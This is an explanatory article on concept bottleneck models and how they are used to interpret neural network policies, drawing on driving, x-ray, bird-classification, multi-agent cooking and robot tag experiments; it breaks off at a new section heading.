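# Concept bottleneck models and their use in explaining neural network policies

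## What is a neural network policy, and why explain it in concepts?

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first estimates properties of its input that people have named, such as the wing colour of a bird in a photograph, and then computes its output from those estimates alone. A person can read the estimates to see why the model assigned the bird to a certain species. Researchers developed the idea for image classifiers, which label pictures. They have since applied it to policies, the functions that choose actions for game-playing programs, robots, network controllers and cars.

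A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from data. Reading the weights reveals almost nothing about what the network will do, so a typical neural network policy is a black box. For some uses this hardly matters. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) accepts black boxes for advertising but not for self-driving cars, even reliable ones, because a car's vision system may fail and cause a crash that nobody can explain.

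*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2024) describes a milder case. An experimental car was driving itself around a closed site with a safety driver at the wheel, and it consistently stopped at one spot beside a traffic cone. The driver reasonably but wrongly assumed that the cone was the cause.

### The parts of a policy

A state is a description of the situation at one moment. For this car, it is a record of nearby objects that a separate perception system produces from sensor data. For a program that plays a video game, it is usually the picture on the screen. An action is whatever the policy returns, such as a joystick move in the game or a short path for the car to follow. The policy is the function from states to actions. In the notation of *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025), a deterministic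 policy gives one action for each state, π(s) = a. A stochastic policy gives every action a probability, π(a | s), and the agent (whatever does the acting) draws one.

Each action leads to a new state. In many set-ups it also brings a reward, a single number for how well the agent is doing at that moment. The resulting sequence of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory: s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁ and so on. (Engineers who build self-driving cars also use "trajectory" to mean a planned path.) The agent should maximise the total reward over the whole trajectory, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

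Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The agent acts and collects rewards, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to favor actions that led to reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is hard. The agent has to try unfamiliar actions to find good ones while also using the good ones it has already found. Rewards may also come late. A chess program learns whether it won only at the end of the game, and then has to work out which moves led to the result.

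The other common method is to imitate people. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, contrasts having an expert score the agent's behaviour with having an expert show it how to do the task. The simplest version of imitation, behaviour cloning, minimises −Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over recorded pairs of state and action, which raises the probability the policy gives to whatever the person did.

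The car beside the cone learned from people in a slightly different way. Kenny and colleagues used 80 hours of expert driving to train a network that scores a path higher the closer it is to what a person would have driven, and the car follows the highest-scoring path. The score serves as a reward, so this variant is called inverse reinforcement learning. Neither scores nor demonstrations have to include reasons, so a policy can learn to brake in mostly the right places without containing any rule about cones that a person could look up.

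### How a policy differs from an image classifier

Most methods for explaining neural networks began with image classifiers, and they don't fit policies well. A classifier's label doesn't affect the next picture it receives, but when a policy brakes a car, the braking changes the scene a second later. Gammelli and colleagues point out that this breaks a standard assumption of statistical learning, that the examples are independent of one another. It also means that one mistake can lead to another. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which can lead the robot to observations its training never covered, where its next action is likely to be worse.

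The cause of a stop may lie several decisions back, but few methods explain sequences of actions. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers and counted 176 works that explain a policy as a whole, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain a sequence of actions. Saulières suspects that the gap comes from the influence of work on classifiers, which have no sequences to explain. A dashboard that shows concept values moment by moment also doesn't explain how earlier decisions led to the current one.

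Policies also face situations with several good answers. A photograph of a husky has one correct label, but a driver who meets a cone in the lane can pass it on the left, pass it on the right or stop. *Physical AI* treats the averaging of distinct strategies as a separate source of error, one that does not arise in labelling huskies. The average of passing left and passing right would take the car straight into the cone. Having several good answers also makes actions harder to explain. "Approaching stopped vehicle" could explain a lane change as well as it explains braking, so an explanation of why the car braked must also show how the policy got from that description to braking.

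### What a heat map shows and what a concept adds

To help the driver, an engineer could add a heat map to the dashboard, which is a popular choice. A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most affect the policy's output. One way to make it is to blur a small patch, run the policy again, measure how much the output changes, and repeat across the image. Saulières found 32 works that use such maps to explain an agent's actions.

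If the map highlighted the cone, the driver would learn that this part of the scene affected the decision, but not whether the network treated it as a cone or as the back of a parked car. Rudin and colleagues compare this to an estate agent who says that a price depends on the roof and the backyard but doesn't explain how. An earlier paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), makes the same point with a picture of a dog, where the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

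Heat maps leave out part of the explanation, and people tend to fill it in themselves. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers on reinforcement learning and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims based on heat maps. Forty of the claims proposed what the policy had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested a famous claim of this kind. In the video game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A good strategy is to open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it. Heat maps that glow at the tunnel suggest the policy has learned to aim there. If so, the glow should follow the tunnel when it moves. They mirrored the wall, and in another version the ball and paddle as well, but the glow did not follow the tunnel.

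Their remedy is to state the claim before testing it, in the form "the heat map highlights these concepts, so the policy has learned to represent this, which results in that behaviour." The experimenter then tests the claim by changing the game, for example by moving bricks, rather than by blurring pixels, which produces images the game could never show. A heat map can therefore lead to a proper test, but only after someone has translated it into concepts.

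A concept is a property of a situation that people have named and can recognise, such as "close to cyclist". A concept label is the concept's true value in one situation, and it may come from a person, a program or another model. In one driving dataset that Kenny and colleagues used, "close to another vehicle" was true when the car was within three metres of one. A network trained on enough labelled situations can estimate the concept in new ones. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, list the need for labels among the method's main limitations.

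The test car's dashboard showed concept estimates as percentages. The estimate for "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped beside the cone. The driver now had two possible explanations for the stop, the cone or a false estimate that a stopped vehicle was ahead. If the cone was the cause, the car should drive on once the cone was gone. The team removed it, but the car stopped in the same place with a similar rise in the same concept, though no stopped vehicle was there. The wrong estimate was useful because it pointed to a mistake inside the policy that the driver could not have found by watching the road.

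The test ruled out the cone as the cause of the higher estimate but did not identify what in the scene had caused it. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot explain why the policy matches a scene to a concept.

### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

The cone theory shows how an explanation can satisfy people without being true of the policy. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model arrived at its output. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, and give the example of a judge who relies on a model's explanation of why a defendant is likely to reoffend.

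They also argue that nobody can judge faithfulness by whether an explanation seems sensible, because anyone who could would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. By that standard, the test with the cone removed provides at least some evidence of faithfulness, but the safety driver's opinion of the dashboard provides none. They don't expect any method to be faithful for every input, and would rather ask how faithful it is, on which tasks and for which inputs. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and the indirect tests rest on different assumptions, so their results can vary from one task or model to another.

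### Readable by design or explained afterwards

One response is to build models that people can read instead of explaining black boxes. Rudin, the best-known advocate of this approach, argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so any explanation worth adding to a black box must be wrong somewhere.

A second, more fundamental objection is that an added explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history, and Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations. Fidelity,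 the share of cases in which an approximation gives the same output as the original model, cannot show whether COMPAS does.

Jacovi and Goldberg accept the distinction but doubt the conclusion drawn from it. They argue that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as an explanation added later. Attention mechanisms, the parts of a network that weight some inputs more than others, are a precedent. Researchers once considered them readable by design, but later work called that into doubt.

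Both arguments apply to concept bottlenecks. The model's structure guarantees that the output depends only on the concept values, which is why Kenny and colleagues call their explanations "causally faithful", but it doesn't guarantee that the value named "Approaching stopped vehicle" responds to stopped vehicles and nothing else.

Making a policy readable might also reduce its performance. Rudin and colleagues say there is no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and readability, but the evidence they cite comes largely from tabular data and images, so the trade-off needs to be tested separately for policies.

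Researchers have brought concepts to policies in three ways. They can train a policy from the start with a concept bottleneck inside it, so that it computes every action from concept values. They can wrap a trained policy, replacing its last layer with one part that predicts concepts and another that chooses actions from them, as Kenny and colleagues did for the car that stopped beside the cone. Or they can leave the policy unchanged and train a surrogate, a separate readable model that imitates it. A surrogate's concepts play no part in producing the policy's actions, so it can match nearly all of them and still give the wrong reasons, which is the risk Rudin saw in the COMPAS formula.

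## How does a concept bottleneck model work, and how is it trained?

Most concept-based policies build on a design that *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested on knee x-rays and photographs of birds. The design has two parts. A concept predictor, g, turns the input x into k numbers, one for each concept. A decision head, f, turns those k numbers into the output, so the whole model computes f(g(x)). The concepts are called a "bottleneck" because the decision head receives no other input.

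An engineer can turn an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to k neurons, one per concept, and adding a term to the training loss that pulls each neuron towards its concept's label. Training therefore needs concept labels as well as correct outputs. After training, the model estimates the concepts itself, so new inputs don't need labels.

Koh and colleagues were reviving an older idea. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained 65 classifiers for traits such as gender, grey hair and eyeglasses. A final classifier compared the trait scores of two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person, with an error rate 24% below that of the best earlier method. The team collected more than 125,000 confirmed labels in a month, for less than $5,000. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning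 to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used 85 attributes of 50 kinds of animal to recognise animals for which the system had no training pictures. Networks trained to predict answers directly from pixels then overtook such systems, and concepts gained a reputation for reducing accuracy. Koh and colleagues wanted to know whether concepts still reduced accuracy in modern networks, and what a user could do with the concept values.

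### A braking example

Suppose a car's policy has three concepts, and its decision head computes a weighted sum of their values. The car brakes when the sum is above zero.

| Concept | Value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching stopped vehicle | 0.9 | +4 | +3.6 |
| Close to cyclist | 0.1 | +3 | +0.3 |
| Lane ahead clear | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 |
| Constant | | | −1.0 |
| **Brake score** | | | **+2.3** |

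The score is positive, so the car brakes. If the safety driver sees that there is no stopped vehicle and sets the first value to 0, the score becomes 0 + 0.3 − 0.6 − 1.0 = −1.3, and the car drives on. Replacing a predicted concept value by hand and recomputing the output is called an intervention. Here it corrects the mistake and explains the original decision, because it shows the driver that the car would not have braked without the high value for "approaching stopped vehicle".

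A concept can have a high value without affecting the decision. If the weight on "approaching stopped vehicle" were 0, the dashboard would still show 90%, but the concept would have no effect on the braking. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, warn of this case with a driving policy whose "passenger pickup" concept is active but doesn't affect what the car does. To explain a decision, a person needs the weights or an intervention as well as the concept values.

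When the output is a weighted sum of concept values, each concept's contribution is easy to calculate. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) subtracts a concept's average over the training data from its current value, then multiplies the difference by the concept's weight. If "the lane ahead is clear" has an average of 0.8 and a weight of −2 for braking, a value of 0.3 contributes −2 × (0.3 − 0.8) = +1.0 towards braking. Absent features can therefore count as evidence. When Park's model identified a rose-breasted grosbeak, the largest contributions came from the belly and breast *not* having a solid pattern.

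The decision head can be a weighted sum, which Koh and colleagues used for the birds, or a neural network, such as the small three-layer one they used for the x-rays. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) distinguishes whether people can understand every quantity entering the decision from whether they can follow the calculation that combines them. A bottleneck makes the quantities understandable, at least if each concept value represents the concept it is named after. People can follow the calculation too only if the decision head is simple, such as a weighted sum or a short list of rules.

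The example is a "soft" model because it passes on values such as 0.9, whereas a "hard" model passes on only 0 or 1. Hard values carry less information, which usually lowers accuracy, but the drop can be tiny. Park measured 67.3% for a hard model on the bird photographs and 67.5% for a soft one. Hard values are attractive because they leave less room for leakage, in which a concept value carries information about more than the concept it is named for.

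### Three ways to train the two parts

Each training example is a triple (x, c, y): an input, its concept labels and the right answer. For the car these could be a scene, three yes-or-no labels and whether an expert driver braked. Training needs two measures of error, or losses. The task loss L_Y compares the model's output with y, and the concept loss L_C compares each predicted concept with its label. Koh and colleagues combined them in three ways, here written for one example and summed over the whole dataset in training:

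- **Independent.** Train g to minimise Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ). Separately, train f to minimise L_Y(f(c), y), using the true concept labels as its input.
- **Sequential.** Train g in the same way and then freeze it. Train f to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y), using the predicted concepts as its input.
- **Joint.** Train both together to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ).

In independent training, the decision head learns from perfect labels but then has to work with imperfect estimates. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) gives this mismatch as one reason to prefer sequential training. A sequentially trained head can learn, for instance, to give little weight to "close to cyclist" if the concept predictor is bad at spotting cyclists. Joint training also lets the concepts themselves shift to suit the task.

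The weight λ sets how far the concept scores may shift. In the braking example, suppose the expert did not brake, and the true labels were 0 for the stopped vehicle, 0 for the cyclist and 1 for the clear lane. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label. A brake score of 2.3 corresponds to a 91% probability of braking, so the task loss is −log 0.09, or about 2.4. The three concept losses are 2.3, 0.1 and 1.2, for a total of 3.6. With λ = 1, the concepts account for 60% of the total loss, so training has to reduce their losses too. With λ = 0.01, they account for about 1.5%. Training can then remove nearly all of the loss by moving the three scores to wherever they produce the right braking, whether or not the score named "approaching stopped vehicle" still tracks stopped vehicles.

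As λ approaches 0, joint training produces a standard network with an unusually narrow layer and no concepts in it. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues searched for the λ that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, and chose 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. These values aren't directly comparable, because λ multiplies a sum over 10 concepts for the x-rays and 112 for the birds.

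### X-rays and birds

The x-ray dataset had 36,369 data points, each representing one knee of one patient at one visit. The task was to predict a radiologist's grade for the severity of arthritis, on a scale from 0 to 3. Radiologists had also scored 18 features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Koh and colleagues dropped 8 of these because each was absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays, and used the other 10 as concepts.

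The bird dataset contained 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The crowdworkers who supplied the labels were not bird experts, and they disagreed, for example over whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. The team settled this by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, all of them were given that label.

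| Training | X-ray task error | Bird task error | X-ray concept error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.680 (probe) | 0.093 (probe) |

The x-ray errors are root-mean-square errors, a kind of average distance from the right value, and the bird errors are the share of wrong answers. On x-rays, the bottleneck did not increase the error, and the joint model did slightly better than the standard network, at 0.418 against 0.441. The sequential model also needed about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. On birds, the joint model was wrong 19.9% of the time and the standard network 17.5%. The two schemes that learn the concepts without influence from the task were wrong about 24% of the time.

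Koh and colleagues concluded that there was no overall trade-off between task accuracy and concept accuracy, which seems a little generous for the bird task. The x-ray task went so well because radiologists use these same features to assign the grade, so the concepts come close to defining the answer. By contrast, there is no agreed list of features that defines good driving.

The bottleneck did reduce errors when the background changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of scene for training, such as a forest, and then shuffled the scenes for testing. The standard network got 62.7% of the birds wrong and the joint model 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so black wings appeared against many backgrounds during training, and the concept predictor was less likely to depend on any one of them. The researchers call this a toy experiment and don't expect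 just any set of concepts to have the same effect.

### Reading concept accuracy

Concept accuracy is how often the predicted concepts match their labels. Koh and colleagues treat it as a precondition for everything else, because if the predictions don't match the labels, there is no reason to expect a meaningful result from editing them. The comparison in the last row of the table comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained afterwards to predict a concept from the internal activity of an ordinary network. The probes got 9.3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. When the important concepts are known in advance, training on them works better than relying on an ordinary network to have learned them.

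With 112 attributes, even a 3% error rate means three or four mistakes per photograph. About nine attributes are absent for every one present, so a program that always answered "absent" would be wrong only about 10% of the time. The probes barely beat that error rate. The F1 score is more informative because it gives no credit for correct absences. It was 0.92 for the bottleneck and 0.77 for the probes.

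The problem can be worse for a policy. If a cyclist is nearby in 1% of scenes, a concept predictor that never detects one is still 99% accurate on "close to cyclist". Averaging accuracy over all concepts would hide this failure.

### What corrections achieve

Koh and colleagues simulated interventions with a program that replaced a predicted concept with its true label and recomputed the answer. On x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the task error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. They suggest that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either one alone, but no radiologist took part, and they say that showing this would require studies with people.

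The training scheme affected how much corrections helped. On x-rays, the independent model was slightly worse than the others with no corrections, but it was the best with all ten concepts corrected, because its decision head had learned from true labels. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, the concept values had drifted so far from their labels that replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error.

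When the team replaced the three-layer decision head for the x-rays with a single weighted sum, corrections helped less, although the two versions had similar task and concept accuracy before corrections. The team could not explain the difference. A weighted sum is the easiest decision head to read, so anyone who wants both readable weights and effective corrections should test for both.

Correcting the bird models was more complicated. The decision head of the sequential and joint models took raw scores rather than probabilities, so there was no obvious number to enter for "true". The team used the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training for "true" and the 5th percentile for "false". Feeding probabilities to the decision head instead made corrections work better but raised the joint model's error from 19.9% to 22.4%. The team also corrected related attributes together, so that a single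 answer about wing colour settled all the wing-colour attributes, and chose these groups at random. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several groups had been corrected.

Correcting concepts in random order wastes much of the helper's time. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that a well-informed choice of concepts could cut the task error more than tenfold for the same number of corrections. In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), one selection rule needed 12 corrections on average to halve the error, compared with 43 for random selection. A simple rule is to ask about the concept whose probability is closest to 50%.

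A second inefficiency is that a standard concept bottleneck model estimates each concept separately, so correcting one leaves the others unchanged. In the braking example, "lane ahead clear" stayed at 0.3 after the driver set "approaching stopped vehicle" to 0, although a lane with no stopped vehicle in it is probably clear. Park's model adds a set of typical concept combinations, learned without labels, and estimates how well each one fits the input. A correction makes the combinations that agree with it more probable, which changes the estimates of the other concepts. In the braking example, a "blocked lane" combination would become less probable, and "lane ahead clear" would rise without a separate correction.

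On the bird photographs, five corrections brought Park's model to 96.9% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for a hard model that treats the concepts separately. The majority vote probably contributed to this gain. It gives every bird of a species the same labels, so a few true values greatly narrow down the species, and they may include features that the bird in the photograph doesn't have. Koh and colleagues called their own bird results optimistic for this reason, and also because real helpers make mistakes. Corrections helped less on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of 100 kinds of object. Park's model had an accuracy of 40.0% there without corrections and an average of 51.0% over all stages of correction, compared with 72.4% and 99.3% on the birds.

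### Why a side path spoils the correction

An easier way to get concepts into a network is to add an auxiliary loss, which trains the network to predict both the answer and the concepts from the same internal activity. Koh and colleagues tried this and got the lowest error of all their models on the bird task, 16.2%. But the network doesn't use the concept predictions to produce its answer, so a driver who changed "approaching stopped vehicle" from 0.9 to 0 would not stop the car from braking.

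A list of concepts is rarely complete, so another option is to keep the bottleneck but add a side channel, which carries unnamed information from the input to the decision head. When Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) cut a set of 85 animal attributes to 9 in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, a hard model reached only 68.2% accuracy. Adding a side channel raised accuracy to about 92%, close to that of an unrestricted network.

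Koh and colleagues point out that with a side channel, nobody can cleanly change one concept, because the side channel may also carry information about it. In the braking example, suppose an unnamed quantity adds 2.0 to the score, raising it to 4.3. Setting "approaching stopped vehicle" to 0 removes 3.6 and leaves 0.7, so the car still brakes. The unnamed quantity may reflect something real that the three concepts miss, such as a wet road, or it may be a second copy of the same false impression of a stopped vehicle, which the driver cannot correct.

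Marcou and colleagues reduced the bird attributes to 22 and gave the model a side channel of 500 values. Correcting the concepts then left the model's accuracy almost unchanged, although its concept predictions were as good as those of models that did respond to corrections. With only 20 values in the side channel, corrections still improved its accuracy. The model also responded to corrections with the large side channel when training included a penalty for wrong answers given after all the concepts had been corrected.

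A model can rely on its side channel even when the concepts are enough. Debot and Marra trained models to add two handwritten digits, using the digits as concepts, so the concepts fully determined the sum. They then replaced the side channel with a value that did not depend on the input and counted how often the answer stayed the same. Models trained only for accuracy depended heavily on the side channel, including models that could have computed the sum from the digits alone. The side channel can also compensate for a decision head that is too simple. A weighted sum cannot express "exactly one of these two concepts is true", so a network with a linear head will send that combination through the side channel if it can. When Debot and Marra penalised disagreement between the answers with and without the side channel, the more flexible models learned to do without it.

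### Changing the model and changing the world

An intervention changes a concept's value inside the model, not the thing the concept describes. The relation between a concept and the model's output also need not match a causal relation in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling in an arthritic knee. If swelling accompanies severe arthritis but does not cause it, a model can still use swelling to predict the arthritis grade, and correcting a wrong value for swelling can still improve the prediction. Treating the swelling, however, would not cure the arthritis.

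A standard concept bottleneck model captures only what tends to occur together, so someone who treats its explanation as advice can be badly misled. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) give the example of a lung cancer diagnosis based on two concepts, "smoker" and "cough". A patient might conclude that coughing less would reduce the risk. They propose arranging the concepts in a graph of real causes, which must be either known already or worked out from data and background documents. Rountree and colleagues, who train concept models for driving and for flying an aircraft, acknowledge the same limit by describing every effect they measure as a concept's effect on the model's output, not as an effect of anything in the input.

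The experimental car that stopped beside a traffic cone shows the difference between changing the world and changing a concept's value inside the policy. Kenny and colleagues removed the cone, which tested how the concept predictor responded to it. Setting "Approaching stopped vehicle" to 0 would have tested whether the decision head still stopped the car, without showing whether the cone had affected the concept predictor.

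A correction inside a policy also lasts for only one decision. The concept predictor then computes new values from the next state, and if whatever caused the error is still in view, the error recurs. In the x-ray and bird experiments, researchers could score each correction immediately against a known answer, but how much a corrected brake command helps depends on what happens during the rest of the drive.

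## How is a policy trained with a concept bottleneck from the start?

A policy that learns by reinforcement has only rewards, not a correct answer for every input as in the x-ray and bird experiments. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, therefore kept the concept loss from joint training and replaced the task loss with the loss of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm:

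L = L_RL + λ Σⱼ L_C(ĉⱼ, cⱼ)

Here ĉⱼ is the predicted value of concept j and cⱼ is its label. Minimising L_RL favours actions that led to more reward than expected. Grupen used the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm, which also limits how much the policy changes in one update. For a quantity such as a position, the concept loss is the squared error, and for a yes-or-no concept it is the logarithmic loss from the braking example.

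### One training step

Grupen's main test was a video game in which two agents share a kitchen. They carry tomatoes to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each agent receives its own position and direction, and a picture of the five-by-five block of squares around it. The concepts include where each agent is, which way it faces, whether it is holding a tomato, a dish or soup, and how far the soup has cooked.

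At each step, the concept predictor turns an agent's view into concept estimates, such as 0.3 for "teammate has soup". The decision head turns these estimates into a probability for each of eight actions, and the agent samples an action from these probabilities. The game then returns a reward and the next state. It also supplies the true concept values, since it already tracks facts such as who is holding the soup. The training procedure stores the state, action, reward, next state, concept estimates and true concept values.

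After collecting a batch of these records, the training procedure updates both parts of the policy. The reinforcement learning loss adjusts the decision head and, through it, the concept predictor, while the concept loss adjusts only the concept predictor. If the teammate was holding soup, the concept loss pushes the estimate of 0.3 towards 1, regardless of how well the action turned out.

The concept predictor can start learning before the agents have delivered any soup, because comparing its estimates with the labels shows which estimate was wrong and in which state. The reinforcement learning loss depends on the reward for delivering soup, which comes late and doesn't show which actions earned it.

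Grupen deliberately left concept accuracy out of the reward. An agent rewarded for accurate estimates could increase its reward by avoiding situations where concepts are hard to estimate, such as a crowded corner of the kitchen. Grupen suggests that future work could instead reward agents for visiting states where their estimates are still poor.

### Why the states to label keep changing

A policy produces its own training data, which change as the policy improves. For example, untrained agents in a cooking task rarely finish a soup, so "teammate has soup" is almost always false. A concept predictor trained only on those early states would be bad at recognising soup later, when it matters. Training therefore needs new labels throughout. A simulator provides them for free, but elsewhere someone has to pay for them. LICORICE, a method for training concept policies with fewer labels, tries to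 reduce that cost.

The changing data also complicate sequential training, because many of the states needed to train the concept predictor don't occur until the decision head has been training for some time. Grupen approximated the sequential scheme by training both parts at once while preventing the reinforcement learning loss from changing the concept predictor. In the simplest kitchen, this version eventually earned about as much reward as the jointly trained one.

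The useful concepts can differ from game to game. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that colour is irrelevant in the video game Pong but distinguishes vulnerable ghosts from dangerous ones in Ms. Pac-Man. A game with progressively harder stages may also call for new concepts partway through training.

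A wrong concept value at one step can also cause problems at later steps. Suppose a cook wrongly estimates that its teammate has the soup and walks away from the pot. The soup stays where it is, and the pot may now be outside the cook's view, which makes its next estimates worse. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) note in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that one agent's mistakes also affect its teammates, because they change the situation the others face.

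Corrections can have side effects for the same reason. When Zabounidis and colleagues corrected all of a robot team's concepts except its estimate of the opponents' strategy, that estimate became less accurate. The corrections presumably changed how the robots moved, which led them into situations where the concept predictor was less accurate.

### Using interventions to study a team

Koh and colleagues used interventions to correct mistakes, while Grupen used them to find out what a trained policy depends on. Grupen overwrote a concept with a fixed value throughout a game and measured how much reward the team lost.

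One kitchen had a full set of ingredients and tools on both sides, so two agents could either share the work or cook separately. In one trained pair, the first agent fetched tomatoes and the second carried the dishes. Overwriting everything each agent estimated about its teammate made this pair's reward collapse. The same intervention did not lower the reward of another pair, whose agents worked on opposite sides of the kitchen. In a kitchen divided by a counter, where the agents had to pass each other ingredients, the intervention cut the reward to nearly zero for every policy.

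Overwriting the concepts one at a time suggested that only one of the agents' estimates about their teammates mattered, the direction the teammate was facing. When Grupen trained new policies without that concept, they came to depend on whether the teammate was holding soup. Grupen takes this as evidence that such teams rely on narrow, brittle conventions, which would help explain why they often play badly with unfamiliar partners.

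Grupen also substituted estimates of direction that were typical of normal play, because an arbitrary value might lower the reward simply by being unlike anything in the decision head's training data. The reward still fell.

A loss of reward can also be misleading. In the game Clean Up, agents harvest apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. Interventions tended to lower the rewards of Agents 1 and 2 together, which looked like cooperation. Grupen then used a regression to find which interventions had similar effects, and it linked Agent 1 to Agent 4, which was cleaning the river. Agent 1 had been timing its trips to the apples using its estimates of the pollution level and which way Agent 4 was facing. Without those estimates, it ran into Agent 2, so both lost reward even though they had not been cooperating.

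Clean Up also provided a test for leakage. When Grupen replaced every estimate with its true value, the reward fell slightly. The estimates may therefore have carried some useful information beyond the concepts they were named after, though a decision head that has adapted to imperfect estimates could also do slightly worse with perfect ones.

### Playing tag with real robots

Zabounidis and colleagues trained teams of defenders to play a version of tag. Attackers try to reach a goal, and defenders try to tag them first by getting close enough while facing them. The attackers were not trained but followed scripts that sent them round the left side, round the right side or in random directions.

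The defenders had five kinds of concept: whether an opponent was within range, which strategy the attackers were following, which attacker to pursue, and the relative direction and distance of each opponent. One policy used only these five. A second used range, strategy and target, plus a side channel of unnamed values (23 in the two-against-two game). Training partly removed correlations between the side channel and the concepts, to make the side channel less likely to duplicate them. A third policy had no concepts.

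| Defenders' win rate | No concepts | Three concepts and a side channel | Five concepts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 19% | 51% | 83% |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 16% | 55% | 74% |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 31% | 32% | 78% |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 35% | 10% | 25% |
| Real robots, concepts corrected | – | 0% | 95% |

In simulation, the policy with five concepts won easily. Zabounidis and colleagues also report that it learned from less experience and trained more stably. Some runs with the side channel did about as well as the full concept policy, while others failed.

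These results do not show that concepts make policies better in general, because the policy without concepts was a weak baseline. On the real robots it drove in circles and tagged constantly, whatever the attackers did. Training on the concept labels also taught the other policy part of a strategy as well as how to describe the scene. The "target" label came from a rule to pick the closest attacker and stay with it until it was tagged, which the designers introduced to stop defenders from switching back and forth.

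The researchers then moved the policies to small wheeled robots without any further training. Real robots accelerate and turn differently from simulated ones, and the concept predictor made far more errors on them. It got the target wrong 92% of the time, compared with 20% in simulation, and the strategy wrong 53% of the time, compared with 7%. The win rate fell to 25%. When a program standing in for an expert corrected every wrong concept value at every step, the same policy won 19 of 20 games. The decision head evidently still worked on real robots, and the fault lay almost entirely in the concept predictor.

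That diagnosis is useful, but it doesn't show that an expert could correct robots during play. The two-against-two policy had 13 concept values, too many for a person to check at every step. Correcting only the direction and distance of the opponents was enough to win 80% of the games, and a short formula can compute both from the positions that the motion-capture system was already sending to the robots. An engineer who knew this would use the formula instead of training the concept predictor to estimate those two values.

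Corrections didn't help the policy with the side channel, which lost all 20 of its corrected games. Zabounidis and colleagues suspect that the side channel carried errors that nobody could correct. Their results also support a simpler explanation, which is that this policy had no concepts for direction and distance, so the program could correct only range, strategy and target. When they corrected just those three in the policy *without* a side channel, it won 20% of its games, no better than with no corrections. The experiment changed both the list of concepts and the side channel, so it cannot separate their effects.

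Other interventions, in simulation, did show that the concepts influenced behaviour as their names suggest. Forcing "within range" to true made the defenders try to tag much more often. Setting the strategy to "left" moved the whole team left, and giving two defenders the same target reduced their win rate.

### Objects, relations and rules

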